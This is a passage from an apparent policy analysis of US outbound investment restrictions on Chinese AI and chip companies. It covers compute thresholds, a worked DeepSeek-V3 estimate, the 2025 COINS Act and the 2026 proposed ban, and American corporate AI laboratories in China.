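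The rule's hardware tests also affect AI investors. It bans investment in Chinese companies that design advanced AI chips, fabricate logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or less, use advanced packaging, or make chip-design software or the main production equipment. It also bans investment in Chinese companies that build or install supercomputers above a set performance. Investors must notify the US government when they invest in other Chinese chip designers, manufacturers or packagers. For quantum technology, the rule contains only a ban, whereas for AI and chips it also has a notification category.

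### What the investor should have known

The rule holds an investor responsible only for what it knew at the time of the deal, but it defines knowledge broadly. An investor knows a fact if it is aware of the fact, is aware that the fact is highly probable, or has "reason to know" it. An investor that skips a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" can therefore be liable for what the inquiry would have shown.

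The Treasury considers what the investor asked the target, what written assurances it got or tried to get, and whether it checked the answers against public records and commercial databases. It also considers whether the investor deliberately avoided finding out. Evasive answers and a refusal to give assurances are warning signs. Some commenters objected that Chinese law or privacy rules might stop a target from answering, but the Treasury still expected a diligent investor to find out enough. If a target refuses for a genuine legal reason, the investor's attempt to ask counts in its favour, but the refusal still counts as a warning sign.

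The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, had asked for examples of warning signs and of adequate due-diligence records (USCBC, 2024). The final rule names some warning signs, but the Treasury judges each case on all the facts, so no set of steps guarantees that it will find an investor compliant.

An American who bought shares in a Chinese company in good faith can keep them if the company starts military work a year later. But investing in the next funding round is a new transaction, so the investor has to repeat the whole analysis. One commenter warned that this could have a "dramatic chilling effect" on investors who want to support a company through several rounds. The Treasury answered that an exemption for later rounds would allow investments that the rule otherwise bans.

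### Reports and penalties

The 30-day deadline for reporting a notifiable deal runs from the first transfer of any interest or right. The report has to give:

- the value of the deal and the commercial reason for it
- the investor's resulting stake and board seats, and any commitment to invest more
- the target's owner, directors and officers
- the listed work that brings the deal under the rule
- the known uses and users of the target's technology

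The chief executive or an authorized deputy certifies the report, and a knowingly false statement is a crime. The investor must keep the report and supporting papers, such as pitch decks and due-diligence files, for ten years. The Treasury may follow up with questions or send only an automatic acknowledgement.

If an investor learns only after closing that a deal was covered, it has 30 days from then to report it, even if the deal was prohibited. The investor must explain why it did not know earlier and what checks it made. Reporting the deal is not a defence, because the Treasury may still conclude that the investor had reason to know.

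The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Kharon gives the sum as $377,700, the figure the Treasury set in January 2025. The fine for a small deal can therefore exceed twice the deal's value. Twice Amidi's investment would have been about $185,000, so the fixed limit applied, and the fine was $200,000, a little over half that limit. The rule sets no general minimum deal size for reporting.

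A court can punish a wilful violation with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can undo a prohibited deal, but not a notifiable deal that the investor failed to report.

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* encourages investors to disclose their violations promptly and completely, which can count in their favour. A disclosure may not count as voluntary if someone else has already told the Treasury about the conduct, or if the rule required the investor to report it. The Treasury found the Amidi deal through its own market monitoring.

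### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a private Chinese AI company, released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, a week before the rule took effect. Suppose a Californian venture fund had bought 2 percent of the company for cash in early January 2025. The rule could apply because the fund is a US person buying private shares in a Chinese AI developer. If DeepSeek was on none of the US lists and intended no military, intelligence or surveillance use, how the rule treats the purchase depends on training compute.

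The fund could estimate it from two published figures. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. DeepSeek trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The total is

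6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about 33 times the notification threshold and a third of the threshold for a ban. Judged by compute alone, the fund could buy the shares but would have to report the purchase within 30 days. The estimate is rough, but the true figure would have to be about three times as high for the purchase to be banned.

The formula should include only the parameters V3 uses for any one token, which are a small part of its total of about 671 billion. The rule counts the operations used in training, and unused parameters add hardly any. An investor who mistakenly used the total could get a figure of about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold for a ban.

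Other facts would change the answer while the compute stayed the same.

| Change to the example | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek intends the model for military decision-making | Prohibited | A military use triggers the ban at any level of compute |
| The developer trained the model mostly on genetic sequences | Prohibited | The limit for biological sequence data is 10^24 |
| The developer is on the Entity List | Prohibited | Listing turns a notifiable deal into a prohibited one |
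| The fund buys a note that it can convert into shares | Notifiable, possibly twice | Both the purchase and the conversion can count |
| The fund makes an ordinary loan at fixed interest | No duty | The loan carries no profit share or governance rights |
| The shares trade on a stock exchange | No duty | The exception for public securities applies |
| The shares trade on an exchange, but the fund also gets a board seat | Notifiable | A board seat goes beyond standard minority protections |
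| An American pension plan commits $1.5 million to a Singaporean fund that buys the stake | No duty | The commitment is below the $2 million limit |
| The plan commits $20 million, without a promise about how the fund will use it | Notifiable, if the plan knew the fund would probably invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology | The limited-partner exception does not apply |

The table does not include the size of the stake because a direct purchase of private shares carries the same duty whether the fund buys 0.1 percent or 20 percent.

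### Why a compute threshold ages

In its 2024 proposal, the U.S. Treasury Department offered 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations as possible thresholds for notification. No commenter stated a preference among them, though one thought the restrictions should start only above 10^26. Treasury chose 10^23 based on how many of the Chinese models publicly known in 2024 each option would cover, and described it as the lower end of the large models then available.

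The main argument for a compute threshold was that investors would not have to judge a developer's intentions. A general-purpose language model can summarize sales figures or an intelligence report, and its developer may not have a particular use in mind. The Treasury argued that a model above the threshold was sophisticated enough to contribute to military or intelligence capabilities whatever its stated purpose. A few commenters wanted to drop the end-use tests and keep only the technical ones.

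The Treasury also said that it had considered other measures of capability and had chosen compute to match President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, eighteen days after the outbound rule took effect.

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As chips get faster and cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, so a ban meant for the most advanced models starts to cover ordinary ones. But better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If a new method cut the compute needed for some capability from 10^25 operations to a third of that, about the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with that capability would be notifiable rather than banned.

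Developers can also improve models with little additional training compute, by training a small model on a larger one's answers or giving a finished model more computing time for each question. The regulation's definitions do not specify whether training compute includes the operations another model used to produce training data.

Three commenters said the thresholds would need updating, and the Treasury agreed that they "will likely need to evolve". The rule requires the Treasury to review them periodically with the Commerce Department. The Treasury said it did not expect to apply a new threshold to past investments. The 2024 thresholds were still in force in October 2026, when the Treasury proposed dropping them.

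Applying the thresholds also depends on what developers disclose. V3's training compute can be estimated because DeepSeek published the necessary figures. If a company publishes neither its model's size nor the amount of training data, an investor has to ask the company for its training compute, and a company that wants American investment has good reason to give a figure below 10^25 operations.

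## The 2025 statute and the proposed ban on investing in Chinese AI

The outbound programme first rested on the national emergency that President Biden declared in 2023, so a later president could have ended the programme by ending the emergency. Congress gave it a firmer legal basis in the COINS Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defence authorization act. The COINS Act adds a title on outbound investment to the Defense Production Act of 1950 and gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 13, 2027, to issue new regulations.

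As of early December 2026, the 2025 rule is still in force, including its compute thresholds and notification category. The regulations the Treasury published on October 22, 2026 are only a proposal. They would not apply to past investments, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The Act also requires the final version to give investors a reasonable time to comply.

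### What Congress decided and what it left open

The Act gives the Treasury more freedom over bans than over reporting. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the Treasury Secretary "may" ban investments in a listed technology but "shall" require investors to report those that remain legal. A future Secretary could lift every ban but would still have to collect the reports. The Act expires after seven years, in December 2032, according to Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on investments*.

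Congress named six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Orrick notes that the Act covers Venezuela only while it remains under the Maduro regime, and the 2026 proposal leaves it out. The longer list probably changes little for now, because sanctions already keep most American money out of the added countries. The law firm Covington made this point when the bill passed the House, and Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) also make it in *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*. But this depends on the sanctions staying in place. ABC News reported that President Trump had waived sanctions on Russia, after a diesel deal, days before the Treasury proposed to restrict investment there.

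The Act lists five sectors, adding high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound, to AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. It doesn't specify which work in these sectors justifies a ban. An earlier version of the bill contained technical limits, but Covington notes that lawmakers removed them and left the details to the Treasury. The Treasury can also add sectors after consulting congressional committees and the public. It has used this power to propose adding biotechnology, according to its announcement, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

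The Act keeps most of the 2025 rule's exceptions, including the one for publicly traded shares. Congress added exceptions for a list of financial services, such as payments, custody and credit ratings, though most of these had never counted as investments. It also added a more substantial exception that lets a bank hold shares briefly while it underwrites a stock offering, which the Treasury had refused to exempt in 2024.

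The Treasury made part of this change itself on December 23, 2025, when its guidance under the existing rule accepted such temporary holdings. According to Egan and colleagues, the same guidance also lets an investor in a listed company have the right to nominate directors without losing the exception, as long as other shareholders of similar size have the same right. A right to appoint a director still takes the investment outside the exception.

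In 2024 the Treasury also refused to publish a list of covered companies. The Act allows but doesn't require it to set up a public database of them. Companies could ask the Treasury to remove their names, and outsiders could confidentially submit evidence that a company should be listed. Because the database would be incomplete, an investor could not assume that a company is not covered just because it isn't listed.

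Investors may gain more from being able to ask the Treasury whether a planned deal would fall under a ban. The new regulations must include a procedure for such questions, and the Treasury can reply in confidence or publish anonymized guidance. Covington describes the inability to get such answers as the biggest compliance problem of the 2025 rule's first 11 months. The replies would not bind the Treasury, though, so they would give investors less protection than companies get when CFIUS clears a deal.

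A separate sanctions provision in the Act lets the President forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of a Chinese company's shares or debt if the company knowingly does significant work in China's defence or surveillance sectors. This power has no exception for listed shares, so a president could use it to block purchases that the outbound rules allow. Its use is entirely discretionary, and Egan and colleagues doubt that it adds much to presidents' existing emergency powers.

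The Act cannot bind investors in other countries. Under it, the Treasury should encourage allied governments to adopt similar controls, and should draw up a strategy for this within 180 days of the new regulations. The Treasury must then report to Congress each year on which governments it hopes to persuade and what obstacles it faces.

Opponents of a broad rule could use a clause under which the Secretary should, "to the extent practicable", minimize the cost and complexity of compliance and choose the least burdensome alternative that achieves the regulation's objectives. The Act places the regulations under the ordinary law on judicial review, so an investor could cite this clause in court. But the wording leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion, and judges often defer to the government on national security.

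### What the Treasury proposed

Lawyers who read the Act did not expect a sweeping rule. In January 2026 Egan and colleagues called the Act "largely a codification exercise" and did not expect the Treasury to deviate significantly from the existing regulations. Covington also thought that most investors' duties were unlikely to change soon. Both firms noted that much would depend on the Treasury. In October the Treasury proposed to ban investment in every covered company that develops AI, although the Act did not require such a broad ban.

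The table compares the proposal with the rule in force. It draws on Rhodium Group, on Wiley and on WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026).

| | 2025 rule (in force) | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Ban, duty to notify or no duty, depending on intended use, training compute and US government lists | Ban for every covered company that develops any AI system |
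| Countries of concern | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| What ties a company to such a country | Headquarters, main place of business, registration, or ownership of at least half | Also direction or control from that country, and main business activities there, wherever the formal headquarters are |
| What turns a notifiable deal into a prohibited one | The target is on the Entity List or certain other lists | Also the Pentagon's 1260H list and a planned list of biotechnology companies; an affiliate's listing is enough |
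| US executives of foreign firms | Must stay out of prohibited deals | Must also report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct |
| Minimum size of deal | No general minimum | More than $50,000 |

The proposal calls an AI system a "super intelligence system", after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but the proposed definition does not require this. Rhodium Group reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

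The test of direction or control comes from the Act, which doesn't define it. Covington gives the example of a chip maker that is 15 percent Chinese-owned, with a representative of the Chinese shareholder on its board. The 2025 rule would not normally cover that company, but the proposal would if the shareholder could direct its management through votes, by contract or in some other way. The test has no percentage threshold, so an American investor would have to study how the board works and what the shareholders have agreed among themselves.

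The wider test of main place of business would stop a company from escaping the rule by moving only its formal headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury probably added it because of its difficulties over Manus.

The 1260H list is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which Congress required in section 1260H of the defence authorization act for 2021. Adding it to the outbound rule would not affect investment in AI developers, which the proposal already bans. It would matter for deals that would otherwise only require notification, such as buying into a Chinese maker of older types of chips. These deals would be prohibited if another company in the target's corporate group were on the list, so investors would have to check the whole group.

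The new reporting duty for American executives would also apply mainly outside AI. The proposal leaves no category of AI developers in which investment is allowed but must be reported, so an American partner in a Hong Kong fund would have to stay out of all deals with covered developers. The reporting duty would apply if the fund bought into, for example, a maker of older chips.

Much of the rest of the proposal covers biotechnology and chips. It would ban investment in many kinds of Chinese companies, including those that use biological systems to make medicines and those that make high-bandwidth memory or optical components for AI data centres. It would require notice of investments in makers of any other chip. American drug companies could still license medicines from Chinese firms, according to *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026).

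### Two companies under both versions

In the DeepSeek example, the 2025 rule lets the Californian venture fund buy 2 percent of the company if it reports the purchase. Under the proposal, the fund could buy the stake only if it cost $50,000 or less. The fund would not have to calculate anything, since DeepSeek plainly develops AI.

Now suppose the fund wants to invest $1 million in an imaginary private company in Chengdu that sells accounting software to small shops. The company's engineers have trained a model that reads receipts and sorts them by type of expense. The model has 100 million parameters and learned from 2 billion tokens, so its training took roughly

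6 × 100 million × 2 billion = 1.2 × 10^18 operations.

This is less than 1/80,000 of the notification threshold of 10^23. If the company intends no military, surveillance or other listed use, the fund has no duties under the 2025 rule and does not have to report the deal. The proposal would ban both this investment and the purchase of DeepSeek shares.

The answer is less clear if the accounting company builds its feature on another firm's model. Under the 2025 rule, a company that uses such a model without substantively changing it does not count as developing an AI system. The U.S. Treasury Department says the proposal incorporates certain definitions from the existing rule where the Act allows it. If the proposal keeps this part of the definition, the company could stay outside the ban by renting a large model instead of training a tiny one. It could not avoid the ban this way if the ban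 covers developers of anything that runs on a model.

This uncertainty would matter more under the proposal than it does today. In 2024, USCBC asked the Treasury to exclude software that only operates with an AI system from the definition. The Treasury kept it in, but because of the compute and end-use tests, investing in most such software triggered no obligations. Without those tests, the definition alone would determine whether an investment is legal.

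Amidi's Chinese fund put $92,500 into Noematrix, which is more than the proposed minimum. Under the proposal, Amidi would have had to prevent the investment, and reporting it would not have made it legal.

ABC News reports that the proposal would still exempt stock purchases. The fund could therefore buy shares in a listed Chinese AI developer but not in the accounting company.

### The Treasury's reasons, and what the change would cost

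Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule should stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). This is a reason to have an outbound programme, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury would drop the tests it wrote in 2024. Rhodium Group says the reason is that AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to tell advanced models from the rest.

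That is a good reason to replace the compute thresholds, but a weaker one for banning investment in companies whose models are nowhere near advanced. The Treasury could have adjusted the thresholds, as the 2025 rule's periodic reviews were meant to allow, or kept a notification requirement for companies in which AI is a minor feature.

A flat ban should be fairly cheap for the government to run, because officials would no longer have to check a developer's compute or intentions. Congress authorized $150 million for each of the first two fiscal years, but Egan and colleagues report that in January 2026 the Treasury was asking for less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people. A staff of that size would have to answer investors' advance questions and judge who controls companies around the world.

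It is harder to estimate how much investment the ban would stop. The Treasury has received roughly 100 notifications, but these cover chips as well as AI, so probably fewer than 100 reported deals involved AI developers. The proposal would also ban deals that investors don't have to report, such as those with companies like the one in Chengdu, and the notifications don't show how many of these there are.

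The government would also lose the information it now gets from notifications. Investors would not have to report banned investments, so the Treasury would have to rely on its market monitoring.

### Is a ban on all AI too broad?

A broad ban is attractive because it removes the questions investors found hardest to answer. A fund would not have to estimate a start-up's training compute or guess whether the start-up intends to sell to the army. The start-up could not get American money by understating its compute, presenting military software as civilian, or training more efficiently.

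Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the proposal. He told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as technology transfers can. Congress gave a related reason in the Act, which refers to "countless known and unknown entities" developing technologies with both civilian and military uses. If officials don't know which companies these are, a ban on the whole category would still cover the many that a list of names would miss.

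But a ban on the whole category also covers companies that nobody is worried about. Many software companies now train or adapt models, and so do makers of cars and industrial machines. As more of them do so, the ban would cover more of China's private companies each year without any official deciding that it should. Technological change made the compute thresholds outdated, and it would alter the effect of a ban on "any AI system" just as much, even if the wording stayed the same.

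The proposal would also make the question about technology easier for investors but the question about nationality harder, because they would have to look for Chinese influence over companies that the present ownership test leaves out. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, expects the rule "will require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk". His firm earns money from such programmes, but Covington's example of the 15 percent shareholder makes his prediction plausible.

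Investors from allied countries could still fund the companies that Americans had to avoid. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American business groups supported the programme's earlier, narrower approach but worried that foreign firms would take any business American firms lost in China. Rhodium Group says the duties on American executives could make them a liability to foreign employers. A Singaporean fund that wants to invest in Chinese AI, for example, would have a reason to hire a Canadian partner instead of an American. Rhodium Group expects Washington to respond by pressing its trading partners to adopt similar rules, using the economic security provisions in recent trade deals.

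China's Ministry of Commerce asked the United States on October 24 to drop the proposal, warning of damage to economic ties, according to The News International's *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). The ministry would probably have objected to a narrower expansion too, so its protest is little help in judging whether this one is too broad.

The weakest part of the proposal is its treatment of companies like the one in Chengdu. A duty to notify would let the Treasury count such investments by Americans, cost investors much less than a ban, and fit the Act's preference for the least burdensome alternative. The Treasury would then have to define a minor use of AI, and some companies would try to fit the definition. But even if the Treasury defined it badly, it would still receive a report of the deal.

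Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process". After the comment period ends, the Treasury will have 96 days before the Act's deadline to decide whether to narrow the ban.

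## Company AI laboratories and joint ventures abroad

The outbound rules can apply to a company that its American investor already owns outright. If an American software firm incorporates a research subsidiary in Beijing, the subsidiary counts as Chinese because it is registered there, and its work determines whether the parent may put more money into it. A laboratory in London or Bangalore normally falls outside these rules unless it has a Chinese partner or owner. Its parent deals mainly with the host country's law and with US export controls.

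### Opening a laboratory in China

The 2025 rule's greenfield provision covers the "acquisition, leasing, or other development of operations, land, property, or other assets" in China. It applies if the American company knows or plans that the project will create a covered foreign person or move a Chinese company into a listed activity that is new to it. The provision therefore doesn't apply if a firm rents a floor in Beijing for its sales staff, but it does if the floor is for a team that will train models above the compute thresholds.

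The draft rule applied when the company "intends" such a result. USCBC asked why mere intent should be enough, and WilmerHale's (2024) comparison of the two texts shows that the Treasury changed the word to "plans". The change probably makes little difference, since companies that lease laboratory space usually have a plan for it.

The rule's definition of an entity includes branches, so a company can't safely assume that setting up a laboratory as a branch instead of a subsidiary avoids the greenfield provision.

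The AI tests for start-ups also apply to a new laboratory. If its researchers plan to train only small models for ordinary civilian uses, such as speech recognition, the parent company does not have to report the laboratory. If they plan a model that needs 10^24 operations to train, the parent must report it. If the model needs more than 10^25, the parent may not open the laboratory.

The American firm could instead commission the research from an independent Chinese laboratory. According to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), licensing, consulting and procurement contracts fall outside the rule unless the parties use them to evade it. Americans may also take jobs at Chinese companies that receive restricted investment. The rule therefore restricts owning a Chinese laboratory more than hiring one, even though a hired laboratory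 keeps the experience and its American customer has less control over its later work. The Treasury could narrow this gap under the COINS Act, which, according to Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025), authorizes it to cover other kinds of transaction that contribute to a country of concern's military, surveillance or cyber capabilities.

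### What an existing laboratory may do

Under the 2025 rule, an existing laboratory in China may keep operating. Suppose a Beijing subsidiary has trained translation models above the notification threshold since 2023, and its American parent buys $20 million of new shares in it to pay salaries. The parent is buying shares in a covered foreign person, but the intracompany exception applies. The exception covers a transaction with a controlled foreign entity if the transaction "maintains covered activities" that the entity was engaged in before January 2, 2025. It also covers support for work that isn't a covered activity.

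It is less certain that the exception covers expansion, because the rule doesn't define "maintains". Paying the same team clearly qualifies, but tripling the team may not. The greenfield provision doesn't restrict growth in an existing activity, since it applies only when a company takes up a new one. The doubt is about new share capital, and a parent that pays its subsidiary a fee for research under a service contract buys no shares, so it may not need the exception.

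An older laboratory isn't exempt when it starts listed work for the first time. The phrase "other development of operations" is broad enough to include a new project in an existing building, at least if the parent planned it. The Treasury Department also says that, under the end-use tests, investors should assess each version of an AI system as a distinct system. If researchers adapt an old image model to control robots, its earlier use in photo search doesn't exempt the new version. The parent also can't avoid its duties by letting the Chinese subsidiary sign the lease, because it must report or prevent the subsidiary's covered deals.

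The COINS Act keeps this structure. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* says that the Act still covers certain greenfield deals and "brownfield" deals, which build on existing operations, and that it excepts certain intracompany transfers. The proposal would affect laboratories mainly through its ban on developing any AI system. The right-hand column below assumes that the Treasury carries over the present greenfield test and intracompany exception.

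| What the American parent does in China | 2025 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps funding listed AI work that began before January 2, 2025 | Allowed, no report | Probably allowed |
| Funds a larger team for the same work | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, with the same doubt about "maintains" |
| Has an existing laboratory start building small civilian models for the first time | Usually no duty | Prohibited |
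| Has it start training models above 10^23 operations | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Has it start training models above 10^25 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Opens a new laboratory to develop civilian AI | Depends on compute and intended use | Prohibited |

The proposed rules would not apply to past investments, but a parent's next purchase of shares in its laboratory would count as a new transaction. If the exception kept its cut-off date of January 2, 2025, a laboratory that began building small models in June 2025, legally and without filing a report, could lose its parent's funding. A later date would avoid this.

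The proposal could also affect companies that have no AI laboratory. An American manufacturer's subsidiary in Suzhou might want to train a small model to spot scratches on its products. Current rules place no requirements on that work. If all AI development were banned and the present greenfield test stayed in place, a parent that planned the project would be treated as leading a Chinese company into prohibited work. It is hard to see what prohibiting the project would protect, since the subsidiary belongs to the American company and makes its products.

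A parent company needs no permission under the outbound rule to close a laboratory. Selling it for cash does not count as an investment in China, but taking shares in the Chinese buyer as payment does. Whether the laboratory is closed or sold, its staff can stay in China and work for another employer.

### Joint ventures

The 2025 rule covers a joint venture "wherever located" if an American company forms it with a Chinese partner, knowing or intending that it will do listed work. An American company and a Shanghai robotics firm can't avoid the rule by registering their venture in Singapore. The AI tests apply to what the venture will do, and joining the venture is enough to make the Chinese partner a covered foreign person.

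USCBC wanted the Treasury to define a joint venture as a jointly owned legal entity, but the final rule does not define the term. Partners who share staff, costs and results under a contract, without forming a company, therefore have to judge whether they have entered a joint venture.

The intracompany exception requires the American side to be the venture's parent, and in a Chinese venture split evenly between two partners, neither normally is. If such a venture trained large models before 2025 and both partners now buy newly issued shares, the American partner has to report the purchase or refrain from it, even though the venture's work hasn't changed. An American partner with 51 percent could probably use the exception.

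### What export controls add

A company that satisfies the outbound rule still has to check every transfer of technology to its laboratory. The Treasury Department warns that permission under one programme does not count under another.

Sending a controlled chip design from California to a subsidiary in Beijing is an export to China, even though the design never leaves the company. Explaining the design to a Beijing employee on a video call is also an export. If the employee visits California and reads the design there, US law treats this as a deemed export to China. The company needs the same licence in each case.

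Moving the employee to a third country doesn't immediately solve the problem. Under the US export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in Canada can count as a re-export to China. The test is the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so the result can change once the employee becomes a permanent resident of Canada.

Much of what an AI laboratory does falls outside these controls. Published papers, open-source code and most fundamental research are exempt, and the control lists have covered chips and chipmaking technology far more closely than methods for training models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced closed models, but in May it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

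The chip controls have probably constrained laboratories in China more than the knowledge controls have. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, even to a laboratory they own. A parent company can lawfully employ a strong research team in Beijing but may be unable to give it the computers its colleagues use in the United States.

### Microsoft Research Asia

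Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory in November 1998. In December 2015 four of its researchers, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, published ResNet, a design for neural networks with more than a hundred layers. Shortcuts in a ResNet let information skip layers, which makes such deep networks much easier to train. Large language models use the same kind of shortcut.

In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory's researchers had written three papers in 2018 with people affiliated with the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. Senator Marco Rubio was among those who criticized the collaboration.

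By 2023 Microsoft's leaders were debating the laboratory's future, according to *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* by Karen Weise, Cade Metz and David McCabe of the New York Times (2024). US officials had asked whether the company could keep running an 800-person advanced technology laboratory in China. Microsoft told the reporters that it restricted the laboratory's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. It also refused to hire or work with people from universities tied to the Chinese military. Current and former employees said that Microsoft had kept researchers in China off the small teams with early access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, denied that anyone had discussed closing the laboratory.

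The Financial Times reported in June 2023 that Microsoft was seeking visas to transfer some of its best AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver, which could affect 20 to 40 staff. Microsoft confirmed that it was setting up a laboratory in Vancouver. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 employees in China, mostly engineers working on cloud computing and AI, to consider relocating to countries such as the United States, Ireland and Australia. These employees worked across Microsoft's Chinese operations, so the figure doesn't show how many researchers the Beijing laboratory lost.

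A month later, members of the House Homeland Security Committee questioned Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about the company's presence in China. He said that China brought in only about 1.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue and that the company was reducing its engineering staff there. In November 2024 the research group opened a laboratory in Tokyo.

Microsoft took all these steps before the outbound rule came into force. Political pressure, chip controls and the company's own caution had changed the laboratory. The rule's intracompany exception would have let Microsoft continue most of its existing work.

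### Google, IBM and Amazon

Google announced an AI centre in Beijing in December 2017. Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, said the main reason was access to Chinese talent. She pointed out that Chinese authors had contributed 43 percent of the content of the top 100 AI journals in 2015.

In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking US military officer, told senators that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. Google denied working with the Chinese military. That July, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said he and President Trump had looked into the matter and knew of no Google work with the Chinese government that raised concerns, beyond some very minimal open-source work. The two officials may have been answering different questions, since an army can benefit from published software without any contact with its developers.

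IBM closed its China research laboratory around the beginning of 2021, after about 25 years. In August 2024 it told staff that it was shutting its remaining research and development units in China, affecting more than 1,000 people. The Wall Street Journal reported that an IBM executive had blamed a decline in the company's infrastructure business there. Many of these employees worked on products other than AI, so the closure is weaker evidence about AI than its size suggests.

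Amazon's cloud division set up an AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2018 and disbanded it in July 2025. Wang Minjie, a scientist there, wrote on social media that the company had dissolved the team because of "strategic adjustments" amid tension between the United States and China. According to Wang, the laboratory had published more than 100 papers and its software for analysing networks of data had brought Amazon nearly $1 billion in sales. Amazon said only that it had made a difficult business decision to cut some roles.

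The outbound rule can't explain IBM's closures, which came before it took effect, and it probably didn't force Amazon's, since the exception protects continuing work. It may still have made Amazon's Shanghai laboratory less attractive to keep, because a company that isn't sure it will be allowed to start new projects has less reason to pay for existing work.

### Where the laboratories are and where their staff went

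In *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity* (2020), Roxanne Heston and Remco Zwetsloot of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology traced the AI laboratories and staff of large American technology companies. The laboratories were spread across North America, Europe and Asia, but most of the staff were in the United States. About a tenth of the AI laboratories of Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were in China. The number of sites is a poor measure of their importance, because a laboratory with a handful of people counts the same as one with several hundred.

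The careers of the four ResNet authors show how knowledge left the Beijing laboratory. Kaiming He moved to Facebook's AI research group in the United States and later to MIT. The other three went to Chinese firms. Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, which makes self-driving software. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a facial recognition company, where Sun became chief scientist. In October 2019 the US government put Megvii on the Entity List, saying it was implicated in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

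Other former staff built some of China's most important technology businesses. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud division, and Tang Xiaoou founded SenseTime, another AI company that the United States added to the Entity List in 2019. These people are known because they succeeded, so their careers don't show what the average researcher did after leaving.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), a more systematic study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China for study or work. This suggests that China no longer depends much on training abroad, but researchers who stayed may still have been trained by American companies inside China. Daya Guo, a leading contributor to DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, took his doctorate in a joint programme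 between Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft Research Asia, which he could have completed without leaving the country.

### Do these laboratories train competitors?

These laboratories have clearly trained some researchers. Sun took his experience at Microsoft with him when he left for Megvii. The effect was probably greatest in about the first fifteen years of Microsoft's laboratory, when young computer scientists had few other places in China to do research at that level.

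But the parent companies also gained a lot. Microsoft employed the ResNet researchers when they did the work, and by Wang's account Amazon earned far more from its Shanghai software than a small research team would normally cost. A local laboratory can also hire people who don't want to emigrate or can't get a visa. Its staff read Chinese papers, meet Chinese researchers and hear about new work early, which has become more useful as Chinese AI has improved.

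It also matters what the researchers would have done otherwise. Someone whom Microsoft doesn't hire in Beijing may well go straight to Alibaba or DeepSeek. In that case the American laboratory delays a Chinese company's access to the researcher, who may eventually arrive better trained. The comparison is harder still for ResNet, because the paper made the method public and Chinese companies could have used it without hiring any of the researchers who wrote it.

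Closing a laboratory now could help the competitors that critics worry about, because it puts experienced people on the Chinese job market all at once and the parent loses any say over what they work on. Microsoft's approach seems better than a quick closure. It keeps sensitive projects elsewhere, refuses partners with military ties and offers the best staff jobs abroad. However, outsiders can't check how well these internal limits work. Employees may also refuse to move, and those who stay can still resign and join a Chinese company.

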